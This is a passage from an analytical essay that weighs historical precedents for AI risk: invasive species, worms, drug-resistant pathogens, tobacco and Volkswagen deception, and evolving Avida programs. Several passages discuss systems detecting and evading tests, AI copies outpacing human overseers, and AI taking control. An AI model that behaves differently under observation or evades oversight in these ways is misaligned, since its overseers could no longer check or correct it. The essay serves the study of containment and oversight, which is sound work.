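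A few successes can account for most of the harm, so the exact percentage matters less than it might seem. Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023) wrote *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* for IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity research. They count more than 37,000 established alien species, about 3,500 of which have documented harmful effects. That is a little under 10 percent, close to the tens rule's second step, though they expect 3,500 to be an underestimate.

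Yet this minority cost the world more than $423 billion in 2019, at least 30 times Halstead and Righetti's highest combined estimate for WannaCry and NotPetya. The costs have quadrupled every decade since 1970. Some of the harm is also permanent. The brown tree snake, for example, wiped out the Guam flycatcher, which lived nowhere else.

### What stopped the copies

Patching has the best record of any barrier against worms. Halstead and Righetti list 17 major worms since 1998, and 13 of them appeared before 2006. They distrust the damage figures in the underlying dataset but think the decline is real, and they attribute it to better security, including e-mail filters. In 2004 Microsoft turned updates on by default in Windows XP, which raised the share of users with current software from 5 to 90 percent. But data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that half of users took around 100 days to install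 a patch, while Slammer spread in ten minutes. Patching therefore works best when users install the patch before the worm appears.

Every replicator eventually runs out of hosts or habitat, but only after it has done most of its damage. Slammer stopped growing because it had already infected nearly every computer it could, and the rabbits stopped advancing when they reached the far coast. This limit helps mainly when hosts are scarce from the start. Most computers on the 1988 internet were safe from Morris's worm because they were of the wrong type.

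Natural enemies can prevent a species from establishing itself or keep its numbers down. People also introduce enemies on purpose, as Australia did when it released the myxoma virus against rabbits. Roy and colleagues report that such biological control has worked against some plants and invertebrates, and less often against vertebrates. It usually reduces a population without eliminating it. It can also backfire, because the introduced enemy replicates too. The cane toad became a pest in Australia after people brought it in to eat beetles.

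Quarantine works best in places that geography already isolates. Over the past century, 88 percent of eradication attempts on 998 islands succeeded, though people presumably tried most often where they expected to succeed. Most attempts to contain or eradicate invasive species in the sea and in connected rivers and lakes have failed. Preventing arrivals is cheaper than removing them, but 83 percent of countries have no national law specifically on invasive species. The internet is more like connected water than a group of islands, although a company can disconnect its own machines.

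In many cases these barriers were not enough, and people never contained the invasive species. More than 160 years after Austin's shipment, Australia still has about 200 million wild rabbits, which cost its farmers around $200 million a year. This weakens premise 1, that barriers limited the harm from the precedents. A defender could reply that "limited" means only that society survived and could afford the losses. That is true of the rabbits, but it is a much lower standard than containment, and it ignores the extinctions. A defender could also reply that wild organisms are not artifacts, but excluding them would leave the worms as the main precedents for replication. The damage from the two costliest worms was limited partly by a kill switch nobody can explain and by attackers who were targeting one country.

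The failure to contain invasive species is a reason to worry about any AI that can replicate, whether or not AI is new. Rabbits spread across a continent without planning around the people trying to stop them. They do adapt and act on their own, however, so their spread doesn't show the effect of replication alone.

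## Adaptation in evolving pathogens

Closing the security hole that Slammer exploited protected a computer from it permanently, because the worm could not change. Drugs rarely give such lasting protection. Bacteria and viruses change as they multiply, and when a drug kills nearly all of them, the few survivors produce the next generation. Pathogens are the best-documented precedent for adaptation, but they don't show it in isolation, because they adapt by selection, which requires replication.

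### Selection and learning

Selection requires that members of a population differ (variation), that some of the differences affect which members survive and reproduce (differential survival), and that offspring tend to inherit those differences (inheritance). In antibiotic resistance, the variation comes from copying errors (mutations) that make a few bacteria slightly less sensitive to the drug, and their descendants inherit these mutations.

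Learning changes an individual instead. A rat can itself learn to avoid a bait, while a bacterial population becomes resistant only because most of its members die. Learning can be much faster because it doesn't require new generations. But bacteria pass on their resistance automatically, whereas a rat's young have to learn to avoid the bait themselves.

Much learning is trial and error, which has about as little foresight as natural selection. But some learners can also plan, so they can take a step with no immediate benefit to make a later one possible. Selection normally favors a mutation only if it is useful at once. A mutation that would help only alongside a second one becomes more common only by luck until the second appears.

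### Antibiotic resistance

Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, built a dish that makes these steps visible. It is 120 centimeters long and 60 wide, and filled with black jelly on which *E. coli* show up white. The researchers put no antibiotic at the two ends and raised the dose in tenfold steps toward the middle. Doses of the drug trimethoprim ran from 3 to 3,000 times the amount that stops ordinary *E. coli* from growing, and doses of ciprofloxacin ran from 20 to 20,000 times that amount.

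The bacteria swam inward until they met a dose that stopped them. Then a mutant that could tolerate that dose appeared, and its descendants spread across the next band until the next dose stopped them. The bacteria took 10 days to adapt to the highest dose of trimethoprim and 12 days for ciprofloxacin. Resistance in samples from the middle of the dish was 10,000 times the original level for trimethoprim and 100,000 times for ciprofloxacin.

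In a second experiment, some of the bacteria had to spread straight from no drug to a very high dose, and they never managed it with either drug. They could get there through a band with a moderate dose in between, though less easily if that dose was too high. These bacteria were capable of evolving high resistance, since they had done so in under two weeks in the first experiment. But they needed several mutations, and the carriers of each one had to become numerous before the next was likely to occur.

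The most resistant bacteria did not always lead the advance, because selection favored those that were fit enough and in the right place. Mutations that increased resistance often weakened growth, and further "compensatory" mutations restored it. With ciprofloxacin, many bacteria with compensatory mutations were more resistant than those at the front, but they were trapped behind it because their neighbors had used up the food. When the researchers moved some of the trapped bacteria ahead of the front, they grew at a dose that the bacteria at the front could not tolerate.

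The dish is not a model of a patient, and its size allowed a large bacterial population in which mutations could arise. Still, the result does not seem limited to two drugs. In *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance*, *E. coli* crossed five rising doses of ampicillin within 9 days and became more than 400 times as resistant.

The same process kills many people in hospitals and homes. Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, estimate that 4.71 million deaths in 2021 were associated with resistant bacteria, meaning that they would not have happened if the patients had had no infection. Of these, 1.14 million were attributable to the resistance, meaning that they would not have happened if drugs could still have treated the infections. The second figure is the better measure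 of the harm from adaptation. Both come from statistical models that also cover countries with no data.

Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from antibiotic resistance fell by more than half among children under five but rose by more than 80 percent among people aged 70 and over. Naghavi and colleagues forecast 1.91 million deaths attributable to resistance in 2050. Antibiotics still save many lives, but with more than a million deaths a year from resistance, premise 1, that barriers limited the harm from the precedents, is hard to accept for pathogens without qualification.

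### The myxoma virus

The myxoma virus and Australia's rabbits adapted to each other. The virus causes little more than a skin growth in its natural host, a South American rabbit. In European rabbits, the species that overran Australia, it causes myxomatosis, and the strain researchers released in 1950 killed up to 99.8 percent of the animals it infected. Kerr, Liu and colleagues (2015) recount in *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* that the virus at first seemed to die out at the trial sites. It reappeared that December, after floods had allowed mosquitoes to breed in normally dry country, and the mosquitoes carried it across much of the southeast.

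Slightly milder strains of myxoma virus dominated within two years, though they still killed 90 to 99 percent of infected rabbits, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*. For about 30 years, most of the viruses researchers collected belonged to a grade that killed 70 to 95 percent. This is probably because strains between the extremes kept rabbits infectious the longest. The original strain killed a rabbit in less than two weeks, which gave mosquitoes little time to pick up the virus from its skin. Very mild strains also spread poorly, because the rabbit's immune system soon controlled them.

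The rabbits also evolved resistance. Researchers caught young rabbits at one site in New South Wales over seven years and infected them with the same test strain. The death rate fell from 90 percent to 26 percent in about seven generations. *Parallel adaptation of rabbit populations to myxoma virus* compared the genes of rabbits from before and after the epidemics and found that selection had favored the same gene variants in Australia, France and the United Kingdom. These variants already existed in the population, so adaptation did not require new mutations.

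Pathogens do not always become milder with time, although the early decades of myxoma virus suggested that they might. *Next step in the ongoing arms race between myxoma virus* (2017) reports that most of the 1990s viruses tested in laboratory rabbits with no resistance caused a lethal collapse of the immune system similar to septic shock. Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues point out in *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (2022) that some of these viruses killed faster than the original strain. They found that viruses from 2012 to 2015 could all kill in a similar way, although some were much milder overall. Throughout, selection favored the viruses that spread best in the rabbits of the time, whether they were more or less lethal.

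The virus remained useful for controlling rabbits even after it adapted. By the early 1990s, Australia's rabbit population was perhaps 5 percent of its earlier level in farming areas and 25 percent in the drier rangelands. These estimates are rough because nobody knows how many rabbits there were in 1950.

### Three drugs against HIV

Doctors have been more successful at preventing HIV from adapting. Resistance to the first HIV drugs evolved in nearly all patients within six months. Three-drug combinations followed in 1995, and a simple calculation shows why they should work.

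Suppose that 1 in 100,000 new copies of the virus is resistant to any given drug, and that resistance to one drug has no bearing on resistance to another. A copy resistant to all three then arises once in 100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000, or 10<sup>15</sup>, copies. *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection* gives a mutation rate of about 3 in 100,000 for each letter of the genome, so the assumption is roughly realistic for a drug that one particular mutation can defeat. It also gives an estimate of about 100 million newly infected cells a day in a patient with a chronic infection. Counting one new copy for each such cell gives these results:

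| Drugs taken together | Share of copies resistant to all of them | Expected wait for one such copy |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 10<sup>5</sup> | About 1,000 arise every day |
| Two | 1 in 10<sup>10</sup> | 100 days |
| Three | 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> | About 27,000 years |

Patients thus carry virus resistant to any single drug before treatment starts. Giving them three drugs one after another would not help much, because the virus that survived the first drug would multiply back to its earlier numbers, and about 1,000 of its new copies each day would resist the second. Giving all three at once removes these intermediate steps, much as Baym's team did when they left out the moderate doses.

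The number of patients also matters. According to CDC's *Monitoring HIV Drug Resistance Fact Sheet*, one American aid program alone provided HIV treatment to over 20 million people in 2025. If each of them still had 100 million newly infected cells a day, then by this calculation about two copies resistant to all three drugs would arise among them daily. The drugs therefore have to both make resistance improbable and keep the virus from multiplying.

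Feder, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance*, reanalyzed a trial in which 327 patients took lamivudine, stavudine and nelfinavir. The calculation implies that almost certainly none of them would develop resistance, but 79 did within two years. Only eight of the 79 had virus resistant to all three drugs. About half of the others had virus resistant to just one drug, which was always lamivudine. When the virus was resistant to two drugs, they were nearly always lamivudine and nelfinavir. The virus seems to have acquired resistance one step at a time after all, and in a fairly regular order.

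For that to happen, the virus must sometimes have faced fewer than three effective drugs. Missed doses are one possible cause. Drugs leave the body at different speeds, so a patient who skips a dose may have only the longest-lasting drug left. Another possible cause is that some drugs barely reach certain parts of the body, such as the brain.

Feder and colleagues simulated 1,500 patients under each explanation. Missed doses produced resistance in the order seen in patients, but almost all of it arose in the first year, whereas real patients remained at some risk after five years or more. Uneven drug reach produced resistance in later years, but only to lamivudine. Neither explanation fits all the evidence, and both causes may well operate together.

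On either explanation, resistance is most likely to develop to the drug that lasts longest or reaches furthest, because that drug ends up acting alone. Better partner drugs reduce this risk. Among patients in the same trial who took a longer-lasting form of lopinavir in place of nelfinavir, 19 of 326 (6 percent) developed resistance, compared with 24 percent of those who took nelfinavir.

Newer treatments do better. WHO's *HIV drug resistance* (2025) reports that dolutegravir, now the main HIV drug worldwide, achieves lasting suppression of the virus in more than 90 percent of patients who take it as prescribed. Resistance to it is appearing too, but the rate varies widely with who is tested. *HIV Dolutegravir resistance and multiclass failure in Mozambique* found resistance in 13 of 28 people, all of whom still had high levels of virus after six months of extra help with taking their pills.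 The rate can be this high among the few patients whose treatment fails even if it is low among all patients. *HIV viral non-suppression and drug resistance among persons who inject drugs*, a Kenyan study, found major resistance in only 1 of 93 samples that contained detectable virus.

### Barriers to adaptation

Combination therapy depends on two conditions. The first is that no single mutation defeats several of the drugs. This is true of the main classes of HIV drug, but Feder and colleagues note that it often isn't true for bacteria. The second is that strains resistant to all the drugs are not already common. *Preventing antimalarial drug resistance with triple artemisinin-based combination therapies* tested this in two models of malaria. Starting with fewer than 1 percent of parasites resistant to all three drugs made no major difference. When 4 percent were resistant at the start,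 their median share after ten years was 35 percent in one model and 25 percent in the other.

Trade-offs between traits also slow adaptation. The myxoma virus could not both kill very quickly and spread for a long time, and many mutations that protect HIV from drugs make it worse at copying itself. But a trade-off can weaken over time. *HIV Protease* notes that additional mutations can restore the virus's ability to multiply, and Baym and colleagues saw more than 500 compensatory mutants in a single ciprofloxacin experiment.

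Preventing infections is a different kind of barrier because it works whether or not the pathogen is resistant to drugs. Naghavi and colleagues see the fall in deaths among young children as evidence of how much prevention matters. They also estimate that new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, a large group that includes *E. coli*, could avert 11.1 million deaths from resistance by 2050. New drugs are worth developing, but each one again selects for resistant bacteria.

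Vaccines prevent infections too, but pathogens can adapt to the immunity that vaccines produce. Influenza changes so quickly that WHO recommends strains for new vaccines twice a year, once for each hemisphere. Andrew Read, who worked on the myxoma studies, warned in a Penn State article that vaccines that protect people without stopping transmission could speed up the evolution of deadlier viruses. The rabbits' resistance seems to have had that effect on myxoma, but this does not show that any particular human vaccine will.

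Updating vaccines and changing treatments both require surveillance to show which strains are spreading, but this surveillance is often patchy. According to WHO's *HIV drug resistance* (2024), few countries have reported on people in whom dolutegravir fails to suppress the virus. Where laboratories do sample influenza, what they find is a fair guide to what the virus does elsewhere, because a strain does not behave differently when it is being sampled.

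## Strategic behavior in human organizations

Companies and states are the main precedent for strategic behavior because, unlike a strain of influenza, they can behave differently when they know someone is checking. The people inside an organization clearly act strategically, but it is less clear whether the organization is itself an agent or just a convenient name for its executives. The comparison between companies and AI partly depends on the answer.

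### How a group can have aims of its own

List and Pettit (2011) argue in *Group agency* that some groups are agents over and above their members, and that this requires nothing mysterious. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and can act on the two together. Unlike the pedestrians on a street, a firm can meet these conditions. List thinks we should take a firm's agency literally because social scientists can't explain its behavior well without treating it as an agent. Economists model firms as rational profit-seekers, for example, and scholars of the Cold War often model the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game.

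*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) gives an example that makes it harder to maintain that every aim of a firm belongs to some manager. Three employees own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay raise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to give up the raise only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

| | Serious danger? | Effective protection? | Bearable loss? | Give up the raise? |
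|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee's views are consistent, but the majority votes contradict each other. A majority accepts each of the three reasons for giving up the raise, yet every employee votes against giving it up. If the employees vote only on the final question, they keep the raise. If a chairperson takes a vote on each reason and derives the decision from the results, they give it up, and the company is committed to a plan that every employee opposes.

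Pettit argues that a group cannot avoid the problem by never voting on reasons, because its past decisions eventually bear on a new one. List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, also proved that no rule, including majority voting, can accept every consistent combination of individual views, give members equal weight, treat all the questions alike and always produce a complete and consistent set of group views. A group that wants to be consistent must therefore sometimes overrule its members.

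The example assumes that people vote honestly. Employee A, who opposes giving up the raise, could vote that the danger isn't serious even while believing it is. That would make it two votes out of three, and the plan would fail. If members often do this, the group's decisions go back to reflecting what they want. Voting this way is probably harder in a large organization, where different departments settle different questions and few people can see how the answers will combine. So an organization can have aims that no member holds, but it is unclear how common this is. In the two cases below, many individuals knew what was happening.

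### The cigarette companies, 1953 to 2006

In December 1953, soon after researchers reported that cigarette tar caused tumors in mice, the heads of the main American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. On January 4, 1954, the industry published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. In it, the companies denied there was proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised to fund research and cooperate with public health officials.

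The tobacco companies expected smokers, juries and legislators to act more slowly while the science looked unsettled, so they spent heavily to keep it looking that way. One of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a 1969 document that "doubt is our product". Its general counsel had written privately in 1963 that nicotine was addictive. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told a congressional subcommittee under oath that they did not believe it was addictive.

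The design of "light" cigarettes also misled regulators. From 1967 the Federal Trade Commission measured tar with a machine that puffed on each cigarette in a fixed pattern. Many light brands had holes in the filter that diluted the smoke, so the machine measured less tar. But smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips, took deeper puffs, or smoked more. The companies knew this and still marketed the brands as less harmful.

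The US government sued the major tobacco companies in 1999. On August 17, 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had violated federal racketeering law by deceiving the public for about fifty years, and that they were likely to continue. She ordered them to stop using terms such as "light" and to publish corrective statements. She could not make them give up the $280 billion in past profits that the government had sought, because an appeals court had ruled in 2005 that the statute did not allow it. The corrective statements did not appear in newspapers and on television until November 2017.

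On appeal, the companies objected that Kessler had assembled a corporate intention to deceive from what various employees knew. In 2009 the appeals court expressed doubt about any such "collective intent" but upheld most of her ruling, because the evidence supported the inference that individual executives knew their statements were false. Still, the strategy outlasted the executives who devised it in 1953. They had long since left by 2006, and their successors had inherited both the companies' position and the reasons for defending it.

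### Volkswagen's emissions software

According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, its engineers realized in 2006 that the diesel engine they were designing could not both meet new American limits on nitrogen oxides and satisfy customers. They wrote software that used the car's steering position, speed, running time and air pressure to detect an emissions test. In the standard American test, a car follows a set schedule of speeds on rollers, so its steering wheel hardly moves. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test and made them less effective on the road.

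In 2014, West Virginia University researchers working for the International Council on Clean Transportation reported exhaust measurements taken with portable equipment as the cars drove. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW tested the same way mostly stayed within the limit, so road driving alone did not explain the excess. Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults were to blame and recalled the cars for a software update, but California's regulator found that emissions remained too high. On September 18, 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that about 482,000 cars in the country emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen soon said that the software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

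Volkswagen agreed in 2016 to pay up to $14.7 billion in the United States, mostly to buy back cars and compensate their owners. In January 2017 it agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. American judges sentenced two of its employees to prison, one to 40 months and the other to seven years.

Volkswagen's staff devised the strategy for deceiving regulators, and the cars' software only carried it out. The software matched sensor readings to a pattern and switched modes. It had no model of regulators and no goal of avoiding them. When the researchers tested the cars on the road, the software ran as usual, and the cars produced the emissions it was supposed to hide. The staff, by contrast, responded to the same tests by inventing an explanation and offering a recall. They had also revised the software earlier. In 2012, they suspected that cars were staying in test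 mode too long and wearing out parts, so they began work on a better detector that used the angle of the steering wheel.

A useful way to tell a strategic agent from a strategic device is to change the test. A device fails until somebody redesigns it, whereas an agent looks for another way to reach its goal. This distinction is important for classifying AI. A system could behave differently under observation because a person wrote a rule that makes it do so, or because the system worked out that concealment would help. Only the second would count as strategic behavior by the system.

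### Corporations as slow AI

If companies are agents that can outwit regulators for decades, advanced AI might not be so new. At a conference in Leipzig, the science fiction writer Charles Stross (2017) called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". They are artificial, they are legal persons, and they pursue goals for which any employee, even the chief executive, can be replaced. Whether they make cars or sell insurance, they all need revenue to survive, and some try to rewrite the rules to keep it coming in.

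Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022) uses the comparison between AI and corporations as an objection. The case it criticizes is roughly that advanced AI systems will pursue goals, that those goals will probably conflict badly with human ones, and that the systems will be capable enough to take control of the future. Grace replaces "AI systems" with "corporations" and finds that the argument works about as well. Since people don't generally expect corporations to end humanity, she concludes that the argument proves too much.

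Corporations can be called superhuman because most large achievements are beyond any individual. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician. An AI somewhat smarter than the smartest person could therefore still be less capable than a big company.

Grace anticipates the reply that corporations are safe because they consist of humans who can restrain them, or because they are not smart enough or not coherent enough to be dangerous. She answers that anyone who believes this should add the reason to the argument about AI and show that it explains why AI would be dangerous when corporations are not. That seems right, and defenders of premise 4 likewise have to identify what the precedents lacked.

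Stross draws a much gloomier lesson from the comparison. He credits regulation with successes such as seat belts and crumple zones, but thinks companies too often capture the agencies meant to control them or move faster than the rules. His example is the European requirement that websites warn visitors about cookies, which came in 2011, after other ways of tracking people had become common. He expects such controls to work even worse against true AI. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, objects that she chose the wrong organizations. The American and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any company, and the most powerful organizations should pose the largest risks. Including states makes the record look worse, since they have fought world wars and built nuclear arsenals. Even a few companies, like the East India Company, have ruled territory.

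The most specific reply to Grace is that people in organizations think at human speed, and organizations cannot copy their best members. A company's plans go through meetings and memos, and the people involved need time to read, argue and sleep. If Volkswagen had wanted a thousand more engineers as good as its best one, it would have had to find and train them over many years, and each would have had different knowledge and personal aims. Coordination also gets harder as an organization grows, because ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, while a thousand form 499,500. An AI system with enough chips could run a thousand copies that start with the same knowledge and probably much the same goals.

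These differences are real and of the kind Grace asked for, but they matter more for some plans than for others. An AI might write a misleading report in seconds, whereas Volkswagen's scheme would have needed years of car sales however quickly anyone thought. Grace also argues that the right comparison is with humans who have the latest AI tools, and regulators could use such tools too. The reply is therefore strongest where thinking is the slow part of the work and overseers have to work without AI tools.

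List treats group agents as a special case of AI with social instead of electronic hardware, a view close to Stross's. Another difference, however, is that a group cannot act unless some of its members act, while an AI system, once running, may need little or no human input. In List's terms, people *constitute* a company but only *cause* an AI system to exist. Differences in speed and copying are matters of degree, but this one affects whether anyone inside the system is in a position to refuse.

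### Barriers to harm from organizations

Both deceptions depended on people, some of whom eventually helped to expose them. Merrell Williams, a paralegal, copied thousands of pages from Brown & Williamson's files, and they reached researchers and the press in 1994. Jeffrey Wigand, the company's former head of research, testified against it the following year. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed supervisors and told California's regulator about the software, roughly two weeks before the company formally admitted it.

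But these disclosures came late. Suppose that 40 people know a secret and each has an independent 1 percent chance of revealing it in any year. The chance that the secret lasts nine years, roughly the time from the engineers' decision in 2006 to the announcement in 2015, is 0.99<sup>360</sup>, or about 3 percent. Real conspirators must usually be more reliable or less independent than this assumes. They choose whom to tell, and they share an employer and a fear of prosecution. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted documents as the investigation progressed. Human members are a barrier only when at least one of them is willing to expose the others, and organizations work hard to prevent that.

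Legal liability works on organizations because they have assets to lose and employees who can go to prison. But it can fail when the fault lies in the organization as a whole. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List proposes holding the company itself responsible, provided it can make moral judgments about its choices, has the relevant information and controls what it does.

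He would extend this approach to AI. Regulators would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems met the same conditions or their legal representatives took responsibility. Where neither was realistic, owners could be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they were not at fault. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's paper, objects that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. Strict liability seems more practical for now, though it would work only while a system has an owner who can be found and can afford to pay.

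Organizations act slowly, which gives outsiders time to notice a problem and respond, but this protects people only if the harm is slower still. The public did respond to the evidence about smoking, and the share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 percent in 1965 to about 21 percent in 2006. But smoking killed many millions of Americans over roughly the same period, so it would be odd to say the harm was contained. The tobacco companies' deception accounts for only part of that toll, since honest companies would have sold cigarettes too.

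Rivals of similar ability are perhaps the most dependable barrier, because they don't depend on anyone inside the organization acting on conscience. Competition did little in the cigarette case, since the companies agreed in 1953 to defend themselves together. Governments had more leverage. American regulators refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models, which the company could not sell in the country without approval, until it explained their emissions. Grace imagines a similar balance among AI systems, in which brilliant virtual prosecutors face equally brilliant virtual defense attorneys and little changes overall. That would require the overseers' AI systems to be about as capable as the systems they oversee, and not to side with them the way the cigarette companies sided with one another.

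## Earlier systems that had several of the properties

The cigarette companies and Volkswagen planned around regulators, ran for decades without outsiders directing them, and changed their methods when the rules changed. Australia's rabbits acted on their own, bred, and evolved resistance to a virus. So a loose version of the combination claim, that earlier systems each had only one of the four properties, is false. Premise 2 is the more careful claim that no earlier *artifact* had all four, and the best test is to look at the cases most likely to refute it.

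The table below grades nine systems. "Weak" means a system has a property in a narrow or borderline form. "Strong" means anyone trying to contain the system would have to plan around that property. The grades are judgments, and the contested ones come with a reason.

| System | Artifact? | Autonomy | Replication | Adaptation | Strategic behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital's router | Yes | Weak | None | None | None |
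| Slammer worm | Yes | Weak | Strong | None | None |
| Polymorphic malware | Yes | Weak | Strong | Weak: varies only as its author planned | None: the author planned the disguise |
| Programs in Tierra and Avida | Yes: people wrote their ancestors | Weak | Strong, but only inside a simulated computer | Strong | None: selection produced the concealment |
| Polio vaccine virus | Yes: people weakened a wild virus | Weak: acts alone but has no goal | Strong | Strong | None |
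| Cane toads | No | Strong | Strong | Strong | None |
| Dogs | Arguably, through breeding | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak: simple deception |
| East India Company | No | Strong | Weak: grew but did not copy itself | Strong | Strong |
| Human beings | No | Strong | Strong, though slow | Strong | Strong |

### Malware that changes its form

Early antivirus programs identified each virus by a fixed string of code. From about 1990, virus writers responded with polymorphic malware, which scrambles most of its code differently in each copy, so the programs had no fixed string to search for. This looks a lot like the way influenza escapes immunity by changing its surface.

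The resemblance is shallow because one of the three conditions for selection, inheritance, is usually missing. The copies vary, and scanners catch some and miss others. But each new copy gets a new random disguise, so a copy that evades a scanner doesn't pass its disguise on to its descendants, and improvements don't accumulate. Antivirus companies found a method that worked against many such programs. They ran a suspicious file in a simulated computer until it unscrambled itself, then searched the exposed code.

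Conficker, a worm that first appeared in November 2008, is a harder case because it improved under pressure. Each day its copies checked 250 new web addresses for instructions. A coalition of companies and researchers began registering those addresses first, and in early 2009 the worm's creators released a version that drew on 50,000 addresses a day. The worm and its creators together adapted and behaved strategically, but a system that includes the creators is a criminal group that uses software. The copies themselves only received an update, and they would have stopped improving if police had arrested the creators.

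### Programs that evolved

The biologist Thomas Ray created software that adapted without his help. In 1990 he wrote an 80-instruction program that copied itself. He ran it in Tierra, a simulated computer that introduced random errors into the code. When the memory filled up, Tierra deleted mainly the oldest programs and those that made the most mistakes. Soon there were programs of about 45 instructions that had lost the code for copying and used their neighbors' code instead. Ray called them parasites. Programs that resisted the parasites evolved next, and then programs that exploited the parasites.

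Avida, a similar system that researchers began building in 1993, gives programs extra running time for performing logical operations. In a 2003 experiment, Richard Lenski and colleagues rewarded simple operations as well as a difficult one, and 23 of 50 populations evolved the difficult one. When they rewarded only the difficult operation, none of 50 populations evolved it. The *E. coli* in Baym's dish also needed intermediate steps.

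*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, recounts a less formal episode from Avida that bears more directly on strategic behavior. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He had the system test each mutant in a separate environment and delete any that copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because some programs had evolved to recognize the test's unvarying inputs and stop copying when they met them. Ofria then made the test inputs vary as they did in the main environment, but speeds rose again. This time the programs performed the operations that sped up copying at random, only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck.

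Unlike Volkswagen's software, which failed when researchers changed the test, Ofria's populations found a way around his new test. They did this by trial and error over many generations, and no program in them anticipated anything, so it was adaptation rather than strategic behavior. For Ofria the practical result was much the same. Replication and adaptation together can apparently produce some of what strategic behavior produces, though a great many copies fail in the process.

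These programs could not spread beyond their simulations, because a real computer cannot execute their instructions without the simulator. Ray chose a simulated computer partly for that reason.

### The oral polio vaccine

In the 1950s, the virologist Albert Sabin weakened live polioviruses to make an oral vaccine, an artifact that replicated and adapted in the open world. The weakened virus multiplies in a vaccinated child's gut and produces immunity. In *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV*, a study that the Global Polio Eradication Initiative commissioned, Molodecky and Sutter (2024) credit the vaccine with cutting paralytic polio by more than 99.9 percent since 1988.

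But the virus can regain its ability to paralyze, either within one vaccinated person or while spreading through a community where few people are immune. *The Early Evolution of Oral Poliovirus Vaccine* (Valesano, Taniuchi and colleagues, 2021) followed the early stages of this change in rural Bangladesh by sequencing stool samples from 271 people who had received the type 2 vaccine (polio has three types) or lived with someone who had. In the study's model, one of three mutations that undo the weakening reached more than half of the virus population by week 2, another by week 5 and the third by week 12.

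The same mutations became more common in person after person, which points to strong selection rather than chance. They rose at the same pace whatever vaccines people had received. But so little of the virus's diversity survives the passage from one person to the next that many useful new mutations are lost, which slows the virus's adaptation.

Wild type 2 polio last appeared in 1999, so by the 2010s the vaccine was the only cause of type 2 paralysis. In April 2016, 155 countries and territories withdrew the type 2 vaccine within two weeks. Molodecky and Sutter judge the withdrawal a failure. Over the next eight years, type 2 virus descended from the vaccine paralyzed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, about ten times as many as in a similar period before the withdrawal. Cases peaked at 1,082 in 2020, according to *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024*.

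Molodecky and Sutter think the main cause was that the program responded to outbreaks too late, too narrowly and not well enough. The program's main tool against type 2 outbreaks was live type 2 vaccine, which could itself start new ones. Valesano and colleagues report that nearly half of the outbreaks after the withdrawal came from an earlier response with this vaccine. *Historical and current spatiotemporal patterns of wild and vaccine-derived poliovirus spread* counts 75 outbreaks up to September 2023, with a median of 5 cases, but the largest had 578 and was still growing.

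WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026) gives these figures for all three types:

| Paralytic cases | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to August 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From vaccine-derived virus | 463 | 246 | 112 |
| From wild virus | 99 | 52 | 18 |

The decline in vaccine-derived cases may have stalled, since WHO had counted 111 by the same point in 2025. GPEI's *Polio this week* (2026) reports that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 55 type 2 cases for the year by September 23, compared with seven in all of 2025. In October, Syria reported two infants paralyzed by type 1 vaccine-derived virus, according to CIDRAP's *Syria reports 2 polio cases in Deir Ezzor governorate*. But WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Five African countries end polio outbreaks* (2026) shows that determined vaccination campaigns can stop the spread.

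Since March 2021, health workers have also had a redesigned type 2 vaccine. *Safety of nOPV2 administered during a supplementary immunisation activity in Uganda, 2022* explains that its virus is more genetically stable, which lowers the risk of starting new outbreaks. Some risk may remain, because *Recent emergence of vaccine-derived poliovirus type 2 in Senegal* links one virus sequence to the new vaccine. GPEI's *OPV Cessation* says that routine use of all oral polio vaccines, which contain replicating virus, will end after wild virus is eradicated.

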